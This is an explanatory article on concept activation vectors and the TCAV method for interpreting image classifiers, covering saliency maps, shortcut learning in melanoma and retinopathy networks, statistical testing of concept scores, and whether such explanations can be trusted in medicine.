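# Concept activation vectors as explanations of neural network predictions, and the risk that they mislead in medicine

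## Neural networks, their explanations and why medicine asks for them

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network used to represent a concept, a property people can name, such as stripes or bleeding in the retina. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced these vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with a procedure called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) that estimates how strongly a concept influences a network's predictions. They tested it on ordinary photographs, for example to estimate how much stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", and on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to explain what a model's predictions depend on. Researchers disagree about whether to rely on it in medicine.

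To show why doctors want explanations, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) asks radiologists to imagine a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". A doctor who receives this report cannot tell whether the model reached the right answer for a bad reason, has little information to work with when it errs, and is still professionally responsible for the judgement. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who criticise such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, list another reason for wanting them, the hope that they will win health workers' trust.

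According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial share of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared use models nobody can interpret directly, perhaps because such models do better on images and genetic data. Explaining these models requires a separate method applied afterwards, such as CAVs.

### From pixels to a prediction

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. This produces another list of numbers, the layer's activations for that picture. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on. The final layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Training uses labelled pictures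 to adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels, without anyone deciding what a given activation should stand for.

Real networks are large. The one that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) learned from 1.2 million pictures and had a layer of 4,096 activations just before its 1,000 logits. But the arithmetic fits in a toy with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, two activations and two classes:

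- a₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 0.8
- a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 0.7
- melanoma logit = 3a₁ − a₂ = 1.7
- harmless mole logit = −a₁ + 2a₂ = 0.6

To get probabilities, the network raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here, the network assigns melanoma a probability of 75%.

The gradient of a logit lists the rate at which the logit changes when each input number changes slightly. Raising x₁ by 0.01 increases the melanoma logit from 1.70 to 1.75, a rate of 5. Raising x₂ by 0.01 instead lowers it to 1.66, a rate of −4. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore (5, −4). TCAV uses the same logit's gradient with respect to the activations, which is (3, −1).

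A gradient describes how the network behaves only near one picture. If the pixels were x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.5, a₁ would be zero, and the gradient with respect to the pixels would become (−1, −1). Brightening the first pixel would then lower the network's score for melanoma, even though the weights are the same.

One reason to work with logits instead of probabilities is that the probability of a class can rise just because the scores for other classes fall. Suppose the mole logit dropped to 0 while the melanoma logit stayed at 1.7. The probability of melanoma would rise to 85%, though the network's score for melanoma had not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score for this reason.

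### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map displays a gradient as an image. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel, dropped the minus signs, and kept the largest of each pixel's three colour-channel values. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model indicates how much the pixel matters, and that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model close to any one picture. In the toy network, the map would have two cells, with values 5 and 4.

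Saliency maps carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, without training the network on object locations. They got 46.4% of the pictures wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on locations. Such maps are now the most common explanation in radiology, usually in a coarser version called Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

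Attribution maps don't show what the network responds to at the locations they mark. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a map for a bird, the Northern Flicker, that marks its black eye and the red stripe on its head. The map would be the same whether colour or shape mattered to the network. In another example, a network estimates people's ages, and the maps for three faces from three age groups all mark the region around the eyes. The paper's own method, which separates the contributions of different parts of the network, identified large irises for the small child and heavy wrinkles for the person over 60.

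*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially alike. Readers cannot see this problem when a paper prints only the map for the correct class. Kim and colleagues add that each map covers a single picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for cats in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. In *ConEx* (October 2026), Elisha, Barkan and colleagues still gave the difficulty of linking highlighted pixels to anything meaningful as a reason for a new concept method.

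Even the location that a saliency map highlights can be unreliable. Durak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and others gradually replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. They found that several popular saliency methods still produced similar maps, which mostly traced edges and textures in the photograph. On mammograms, the brightest point of the map fell inside the expert-outlined lesion only 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the method.

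### Surgical ink and a melanoma network

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the model is not supposed to use. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) gives a clear medical example. It tested a network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin images. The test used 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas. The researchers photographed each lesion unmarked and again with gentian violet surgical ink on the skin, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

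| Pictures of the same lesions | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Moles correctly cleared (specificity) | False alarms among 107 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The false alarms more than tripled, although the moles themselves had not changed. The researchers suspect that marked skin was more common among the melanomas in the training images, so the network learned to treat ink as evidence of cancer. A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the area under the curve (the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random harmless mole) fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink pushed harmless moles over the cut-off but left the ranking largely intact. The network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the ones that never had ink. This suggests that something else around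 the moles was misleading it too, though cropping may also have helped by making the mole fill more of the frame.

Saliency maps linked the blue markings to the false alarms in this case because the ink was beside the mole, in a separate region. A map is much less useful when the shortcut covers the whole picture or overlaps with the lesion. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of five skin classifiers that relied partly on background skin texture and colour balance, neither of which has a specific location that a map could highlight.

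Similar problems occur in other specialties. Durak and colleagues list pneumonia models that relied on signs of portable X-ray machines, which hospitals tend to use for the sickest patients, and models for collapsed lungs that relied on the chest drain used to treat the condition. The problem has persisted since 2019. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of seven kinds of visual artefact in skin images which concluded that current correction methods do not remove this sort of bias.

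### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map over the ink correctly shows what the model used, but a doctor would probably think the explanation was broken. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The map over the ink is faithful but implausible. A map that covered the mole when the score came from the ink would be plausible but unfaithful. This is the dangerous combination, because on the screen the map looks exactly like a good explanation of a good model.

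Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that showing it improves users' decisions cannot either. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the classifier when it highlighted words, and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how it worked. The example is contrived, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve decisions in this way to some extent.

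An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race. The same concern applies to concepts in medical images, because clinical signs often occur together.

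Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that was right everywhere would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness to the model is unrealistic, calling it a "unicorn", but argue that researchers should instead measure whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. Much of the dispute over CAVs is about whether anyone can show that they are faithful enough, and how faithful they need to be when a patient is involved.

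### Finding faults and advising doctors

How much a wrong explanation matters depends a good deal on who is reading it. A developer who sees a map highlight ink in an image can crop out the ink and run the network again to check the explanation. If it was wrong, they have lost an afternoon. A clinician who sees an explanation beside a diagnosis has to make a decision about one patient, usually without being able to rerun anything. A convincing but false explanation may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

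A survey by Bhatt and others, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), found that organisations often used explanations only internally, to help developers troubleshoot, and did not show them to users. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghassemi and colleagues would keep roughly to that division. They think explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not an individual case, where the reader has no sound way to judge the explanation and falls back on intuition.

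Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection mostly concerns images. If a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. If the explanation of a prediction from a health record points to the patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means and can check whether it is sensible. Cinà and colleagues also expect doctors who see explanations case by case to notice and report faults that developers missed. Their reply seems right for records, but the problem remains for images. Concept vectors are an attempt to solve it by attaching a clinical word to what the network responds to. However, a TCAV score describes a whole class of images rather than an individual patient, so it seems more suited to developers than to doctors.

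Researchers have since taken three positions on the method. Some think concept vectors are useful as they are, because they let doctors examine a model in clinical terms. Others think the vectors are useful only with added checks, such as first trying the method on networks built to detect a known concept, as Rahman and colleagues propose. A third group thinks nobody should rely on the vectors for medical decisions, because no after-the-fact explanation of a black box is trustworthy enough.

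## How testing with concept activation vectors works

Testing with concept activation vectors is a fairly short calculation that Kim and colleagues designed for networks that are already trained. It doesn't change the network's weights, and it works for concepts that the developers never labelled. The analyst needs access to the network's activations and gradients, some example pictures of the concept, and pictures from the class being studied.

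### From example pictures to a vector

The analyst first collects concept examples, such as photographs of striped things, and comparison examples, usually random photographs. The calculation defines the concept only by these pictures, and the analyst adds the label "stripes" to the result. The pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and not many are needed. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine to test which concepts matter to the class "dumbbell". Arms ranked as the most important concept, which fitted an earlier finding that a picture generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

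Next, the analyst runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. In an image network, a layer is usually a grid with many activations at each position, and the analyst joins them into one list. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet50, a common image network, has 100,352 activations after its last convolutional layer. Each picture is then a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions.

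The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of points apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The classifier labels an example "concept" if its score is positive and "comparison" if it is negative. The points that score zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If two points a and a′ lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. The CAV is w scaled to length 1, and it points towards the concept examples.

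Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Two concept examples have activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two comparison examples have activations (1, 1) and (1, 3). The line a₁ = 2 runs midway between the two sets. The perpendicular direction towards the concept examples is (1, 0), because only the first activation helps separate the sets.

Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, whether or not the layer contains anything that corresponds to the concept. When a layer has far more activations than there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if both sets are random. The analyst therefore needs to know the CAV accuracy, which is how often the classifier is right about examples it wasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues measured it on held-out pictures, a third as many as they had used for training. Accuracy was high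 throughout the network for colours and rose in later layers for people and objects.

A high CAV accuracy still doesn't show that the concept affects the prediction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses the accuracy to assess whether a network encodes a concept, and treats whether the network uses it as a separate question. For example, a network could separate indoor from outdoor photographs at one layer without the difference affecting its score for "zebra". To check whether it does, the analyst has to examine the computation between that layer and the logit.

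### From the vector to a score

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. If a is the list of activations for an input x, v is the CAV, and h is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the class logit, then

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

∇h(a) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. The analyst needs only one gradient and one dot product for each input, so the network never has to process a picture with more stripes.

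Take the CAV (1, 0) from above and four inputs of the class:

| Input | Gradient of the class logit | Gradient · CAV | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.05, 0.3) | −0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.2 |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a sensitivity above zero:

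TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs) = 3/4 = 0.75

A score of 75% means that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class logit for three of the four pictures. It doesn't mean that the network uses the concept with 75% probability, or that a picture containing the concept has a 75% chance of belonging to the class.

The score also ignores the size of the effect. If all four gradients were a thousand times smaller, the concept would hardly matter to the prediction, but the score would still be 0.75. If the third sensitivity were −5 instead of −0.05, the average sensitivity would be about −1.1, so the concept would lower the class's logit on average, but the score would again be 0.75. Scores of 0.9 for one concept and 0.6 for another show that the first raises the logit in more of the pictures, but not that it raises it by more. Kim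 and colleagues counted signs because the result is easy to read, and noted that one could use a measure that includes magnitude. Schnoor and colleagues do so by replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one.

Scores near 0.5 and 0 are easy to misread. A score of 0.5 could mean that the concept makes no difference, or that it strongly favours the class in half the pictures and strongly opposes it in the rest. A score near 0 usually means that the concept consistently lowers the logit, which is as strong a finding as a score near 1. But a concept with no effect on any picture would also score 0, because a sensitivity of exactly zero does not count as positive.

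A class's probability also depends on the other logits, so it can fall while the class's own logit rises. Suppose "zebra" and "tiger" are the only classes, and a step along "stripes" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.4 and the tiger logit at a rate of 0.9. The sensitivity for "zebra", computed from its logit, is positive, but the probability of "zebra" falls. Some later versions of the method, including the one in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), use the probability instead, which would make the sensitivity negative in this example.

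The count also becomes uninformative at layers too close to the output. In the toy network described earlier, the melanoma logit's gradient with respect to the activations is (3, −1) for every picture. Every picture therefore has a sensitivity of 3 to the CAV (1, 0), which gives a score of 1, and a sensitivity of −1 to the CAV (0, 1), which gives a score of 0. The score can't fall between 0 and 1 because only a weighted sum comes after that layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave out such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*. The four inputs in the table can have different gradients only if the network applies a non-linear function after the layer.

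### Could the score be an accident?

Random pictures also yield a CAV, and therefore a TCAV score, which may be high by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole calculation, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random comparison examples each time. Each run gives a slightly different CAV and its own score. They reason that the scores should be consistent if the vector is meaningful.

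They then run a two-sided t-test, which asks how surprising the average score would be, in either direction, if the true average were 0.5. The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. The test removed some odd results. For example, at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

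Passing the test makes it unlikely that the average score differs from 0.5 only because of which comparison pictures the analyst drew. It is little evidence that the effect is large or that single runs agree. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t is about 4.5 and the p-value is roughly 0.00001, although the concept raises the logit in barely more than half the pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four runs in ten score below 0.5. With 20 runs and the same average and spread, t is 0.9, which is far from significant. Because t grows with the number of runs, almost any concept will pass if the analyst does enough of them.

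The correction is also mild. Someone who tests ten concepts at nine layers runs 90 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, about two should pass by chance even if none of the concepts matters.

A more serious gap is that all 500 runs use the same concept examples. If the "concept" were a fixed set of 50 random photographs that happened to include many beaches, each run would compare these photographs with new ones, and each CAV would point partly towards beaches. The scores might well agree with one another, and the meaningless concept would then pass the test.

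Later researchers therefore compare the concept's scores with scores from random vectors, which they get by training the classifier to separate one random set from another. Nicolson and colleagues compute 30 CAVs for each concept and use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, with a threshold of 0.01. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes the same practice and gives 0.5 as the expected score for random sets. Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and therefore the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Over many random pairs, the scores should average about 0.5.

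But if the random scores average 0.5 anyway, comparing averages shows only that the concept's average differs from 0.5, and a meaningless vector may typically have a more extreme score. Suppose that half of 30 random vectors score 0.1 and the other half score 0.9, which can happen near the output, where scores tend towards the extremes. If the 30 concept vectors average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Welch's test gives a p-value below 0.001, so the concept passes. Yet every random vector's score is further from 0.5 than the concept's average is.

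Pfau and colleagues address this problem with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels on the concept and comparison examples, retrain the classifier, and compute the score, up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's. They compared this approach with the t-test on two pairs in which the concept seemed irrelevant to the class: colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. The t-test gave a significant result at every layer they examined, while their method, which combines the permutation test with a correction for multiple tests, gave none.

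Besides changing the test, Pfau and colleagues measured sensitivity differently, by moving the activations a fixed distance along the CAV instead of taking a gradient. When they kept TCAV's sensitivities and changed only the test, the rate of apparent false alarms for sharks fell from 100% to 60%, before any correction. We can't be certain that these were false alarms, since the network may use colour to recognise aprons. But a test that every concept passes can't help an analyst decide which concepts to take seriously.

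These tests check only whether a result could be due to chance, so a vector that consistently picks up the wrong property, such as the lighting in the concept photographs, can pass all of them.

### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, because both vectors reflect what separates hair from random pictures. For finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which use examples of another concept as the comparison set instead of random pictures. With more than two concepts, the comparison set can combine all the others. For example, the CAV for "striped" can be trained on striped pictures against a mix of dotted and meshed ones.

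An ordinary score compares a concept with random pictures, while a relative score compares it with another concept. Suppose that, against random pictures, moving towards stripes raises the zebra logit by 0.5 and moving towards dots raises it by 0.3. Moving from dots to stripes then raises the logit by about 0.2, and moving from stripes to dots lowers it by the same amount. If this holds across the class, the relative score for dots is 0, even though dots raise the logit. With two concepts, the relative scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, so they can't both be high.

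This matters for medicine because Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for the clinical signs of diabetic retinopathy. A high score for one sign therefore indicates that the network favours it over the other signs in the comparison set. Adding a sign to that set or removing one could change the scores for the rest, even with the same network and patients.

### Other ways to represent a concept

Many clinical findings come in degrees, but a CAV only separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Regression concept vectors handle measurements such as the size of cell nuclei. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) applied them to a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images. They took 300 small image patches with hand-outlined nuclei, computed measures such as nuclear area, and fitted a linear regression to predict each measure from the network's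 activations. The regression weights form the vector, which points in the direction in which the measure increases fastest. The formula for sensitivity is the same as for a CAV.

Graziani and colleagues use R², the share of the variation in the measure that the regression explains, instead of CAV accuracy. They dropped two measures of nuclear shape because their R² was low. They also tried keeping only the largest value of each feature across the image grid, which leaves the regression far fewer coefficients to fit. This raised R² for nuclear area from 0.46 to 0.60 at the last layer they list.

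They also replace the TCAV score with a bidirectional score that uses the size of the sensitivities:

Br = R² × (average sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

They then divide each score by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so that scores run from −1 to 1. For the four inputs in the worked example, the average is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.19. With an R² of 0.6, the score before scaling would be about 0.5.

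The two kinds of score can even indicate opposite directions for an effect. For nuclear area, the TCAV score was 0.34, so most patches had sensitivities that weren't positive, but the bidirectional score was 0.10, presumably because the positive sensitivities were larger. In a simpler experiment on handwritten zeros and ones, the digit's area had a TCAV score of 0 and a bidirectional score of −1. Graziani and colleagues write that TCAV identified only eccentricity, which scored 1, as relevant. That seems to be a misreading, since a consistently negative influence would produce a TCAV score of 0.

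The difference-of-means method is a simpler way to get a CAV, without a classifier. It subtracts the average activations of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. The result can differ from the classifier's because, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues, a classifier also picks up unrelated signals that help it separate the sets.

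FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. In the example, this is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0). The overall average always lies on the line between the two group averages, so FastCAV and the difference of means give the same vector once both are scaled to length 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that FastCAV also matches the vector from a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two sets, but only under strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed. In their tests on seven large image networks, the cosine similarity between the FastCAV and support vector machine vectors averaged between 0.81 and 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction), or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees.

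FastCAV's main advantage is speed. It was 46 times faster than the support vector machine on average across the networks. On ResNet50, it took an average of 1.1 seconds per vector, compared with 135 seconds for the support vector machine. CAV accuracy was about the same, including on a chest X-ray network, where it was 72% for FastCAV and 71% for the support vector machine. Since a proper significance test requires dozens or hundreds of vectors for each concept, a faster method makes it practical to test more concepts and layers.

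Concept activation regions drop the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can tell the animals apart. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means also fails, because the average of the striped animals and the average of the plain ones both lie at the centre of the square.

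Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore train a classifier with a curved boundary, which marks out the parts of the space where concept examples are common. Their score is the share of the class's inputs that fall inside this region. It measures how often the layer represents members of the class as having the concept. Because it doesn't use a gradient, it can't replace the TCAV score as a measure of influence. If a layer represents stripes but the rest of the network doesn't use them, zebras will still fall inside the region and the score will be high.

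### What the analyst has to decide

Two analysts can apply TCAV to the same network and concept but do different calculations. For example, they may choose different classifiers. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the official code uses a support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression, which estimates the probability that each example has the concept.

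The choice of comparison examples affects what the classifier learns to detect. If the concept is "microaneurysms" and the comparison pictures are everyday photographs, the classifier can separate the two sets just by recognising retinas. Random retinal photographs are better, but they may differ from the concept examples in disease severity or in the camera used. Photographs of the same retinas with and without the sign would be better still, but they rarely exist. Researchers can create something similar with artificial pictures. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses 100 pictures of scenes with a dog and 100 without.

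| Choice | Kim and colleagues | Examples from later work |
|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | Labelled collections or search results, sometimes 30 pictures | At least 60 pictures (Schmalwasser and colleagues) |
| Comparison examples | Random pictures or other concepts | The same kind of scene without the object (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods*) |
| Layer | All layers of one network, a few late layers of another | Late layers with a CAV accuracy of at least 90% (Nicolson and colleagues) |
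| Way of computing the vector | Linear classifier | Regression on a measurement (Graziani and colleagues), difference of means |
| Class inputs | All inputs with the class label | Validation pictures only (Pfau and colleagues) |
| Sensitivity | Gradient of the logit | Change in probability after a fixed step (Pfau and colleagues) |
| Significance test | About 500 runs against 0.5 | 30 concept vectors against random vectors (Nicolson and colleagues), shuffled labels (Pfau and colleagues) |
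| Reporting | Separate scores for each layer | Average over the layers that passed the test (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods*) |

The choice of class inputs affects what the score measures. Kim and colleagues use every input that carries the class label, including pictures the network gets wrong. A developer who wants to know why the network misses melanomas could compute the score for the missed ones alone, which might differ a lot from the score for the whole class.

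Three layers, two comparison sets, two classifiers and two significance tests already give 24 defensible versions of the same study. A developer who tries several and reports the one that gives the expected clinical sign a high score hasn't broken any rule of the method, but the p-value then understates how likely such a result is to arise by chance. Fixing the choices before looking at any scores would avoid this, and publishing them would let others repeat the calculation.

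## The case that concept vectors let doctors question a model in their own terms

Supporters of concept vectors point out that a network computes with pixels and activations, while a doctor thinks about haemorrhages, scars and the size of cell nuclei. Kim and colleagues describe these as two separate spaces and treat an explanation as a translation from the network's space into the human one. They accept that the translation may fail for some inputs and will never cover every concept people have.

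TCAV has four design goals. Users should need little or no expertise in machine learning. The method should accept any concept, including ones nobody thought of when training the network. It should work on a trained network without changing it. And it should describe a whole class with one number.

The third goal, explaining a model without retraining it, is especially attractive in medicine. The main alternative is to build a model that is interpretable from the start, which is a lot of work for anyone who already has an accurate one. A retrained network would also need its accuracy tested again. TCAV only partly meets the first goal, that users should need little expertise in machine learning. An eye doctor can collect photographs of laser scars without knowing any machine learning, but choosing the layer, the comparison pictures and the significance test takes more expertise.

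Doctors can check a vector by eye. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed executives in suits. A doctor could sort retinal photographs by a vector for microaneurysms in the same way and see whether the top ones contain any.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

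To check whether the scores are right, researchers must already know what a network bases its predictions on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks for this purpose, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They wrote a caption on each picture, so that a network could learn to classify it by the object, the word, or both. Each network's training set had a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every cab carried the word "cab". At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead.

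They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where it should do well if it had relied on the objects and badly if it had relied on the words. They used this accuracy as the reference for the TCAV scores. To compute the scores, they built one vector from each class's pictures and another from its captions, with the rest of the pixels shuffled.

The scores followed the reference closely in the two classes for which the paper shows results. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the picture's score were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. Accuracy without captions and the picture's score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

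This is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network uses, but the test was small and rather easy. A written caption is much easier to distinguish from a cab than one retinal sign is from another. The reference used to check TCAV is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but a network that had learned both cues equally well might score just as high.

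### What people understood from the explanations

Kim and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps would give people the same information. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the two networks with 0% and 100% caption noise. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

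People identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. For cabs in the network with no caption noise, they thought the caption mattered more than the picture, when in fact the picture mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

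The experiment supports the conclusion that saliency maps alone can mislead. It doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because nobody in the study saw TCAV scores. Participants would probably have found the task easy with a labelled score for each of the two concepts, but that would mostly have tested whether they could read a bar chart.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), whose team included two of TCAV's creators, came closer to a fair test in *Best of both worlds*. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network. People given no further explanation were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw class-wide concept scores were right 65% of the time, so the scores didn't help and may have hurt slightly (p = 0.03, before any correction for multiple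 tests). A third group, who saw both class-wide scores and concept scores for each picture, were right 82% of the time.

The scores for single pictures came from a new measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues wanted to replace the gradient because it doesn't show how far a prediction would move. They had also seen TCAV give significant scores to a concept that a network didn't use. One version of their measure subtracts some of the concept from the picture's activations and records the change in the predicted probability:

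ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv)

Here h gives the probability of the class, a is the list of activations, v is the CAV and λ sets how much of the concept to remove. If the probability of "zebra" is 0.90, and removing some of the concept "striped" lowers it to 0.60, the score is 0.30.

Schrouff and colleagues point out that their task may have been unfair to class-wide scores, because the questions were about individual pictures and many were odd cases, including a cross between a zebra and a donkey. But doctors also have to judge individual cases, often odd ones. The benefit was also smallest when the network was wrong, which is when a doctor would need it most. For the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, the third group's accuracy was 74%, compared with 68% for people without explanations, and the difference wasn't significant.

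### Grading diabetic retinopathy

The first medical test of TCAV used a network that grades retinal photographs from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative disease, the most advanced stage). Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs typical of each grade. Kim and colleagues tested whether the network used the same signs, and discussed the results with a medical expert.

At level 4, the signs doctors associate with that grade scored high, and a sign that isn't relevant to it scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) scored high, as expected. But so did HMA, a sign that the paper describes as aneurysms and that is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

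Supporters of the method see this as a useful explanation because a doctor found a possible cause of an error and described the correction in clinical language, with no need to understand activations. A saliency map might have marked the same spots on the retina without showing which of the two signs the network was responding to.

However, the score fits the error less well than the paper suggests. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit in most level 1 eyes. On its own, this should make the network more likely to answer "level 1", whereas the error was that it answered "level 2". HMA could still be responsible if it raised the level 2 logit even more, but Kim and colleagues don't report whether it did. The doctor's explanation is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it by reducing the network's reliance on HMA and checking whether the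 errors became rarer. TCAV can't do this, since it only measures the network without changing it.

### Breast cancer under the microscope

Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by how abnormal the cell nuclei look. Graziani and colleagues asked whether a network that finds tumours in tissue images with 92% accuracy relies on the same features. They recommend starting with a question from experts, such as whether the shape of the nuclei matters, and then choosing concepts to answer it. Their regression concept vectors represented the area of the nuclei and three measures of texture.

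Texture affected the network's predictions more than the size of the nuclei did. On a scale from −1 to 1, contrast scored 0.27, so sharper variation in brightness made the network more likely to predict a tumour. Two measures of texture regularity scored −0.53 and −1, so more regular texture made it less likely to predict one. This broadly agrees with what pathologists look for, though the area of the nuclei, which is also part of grading, scored only 0.10.

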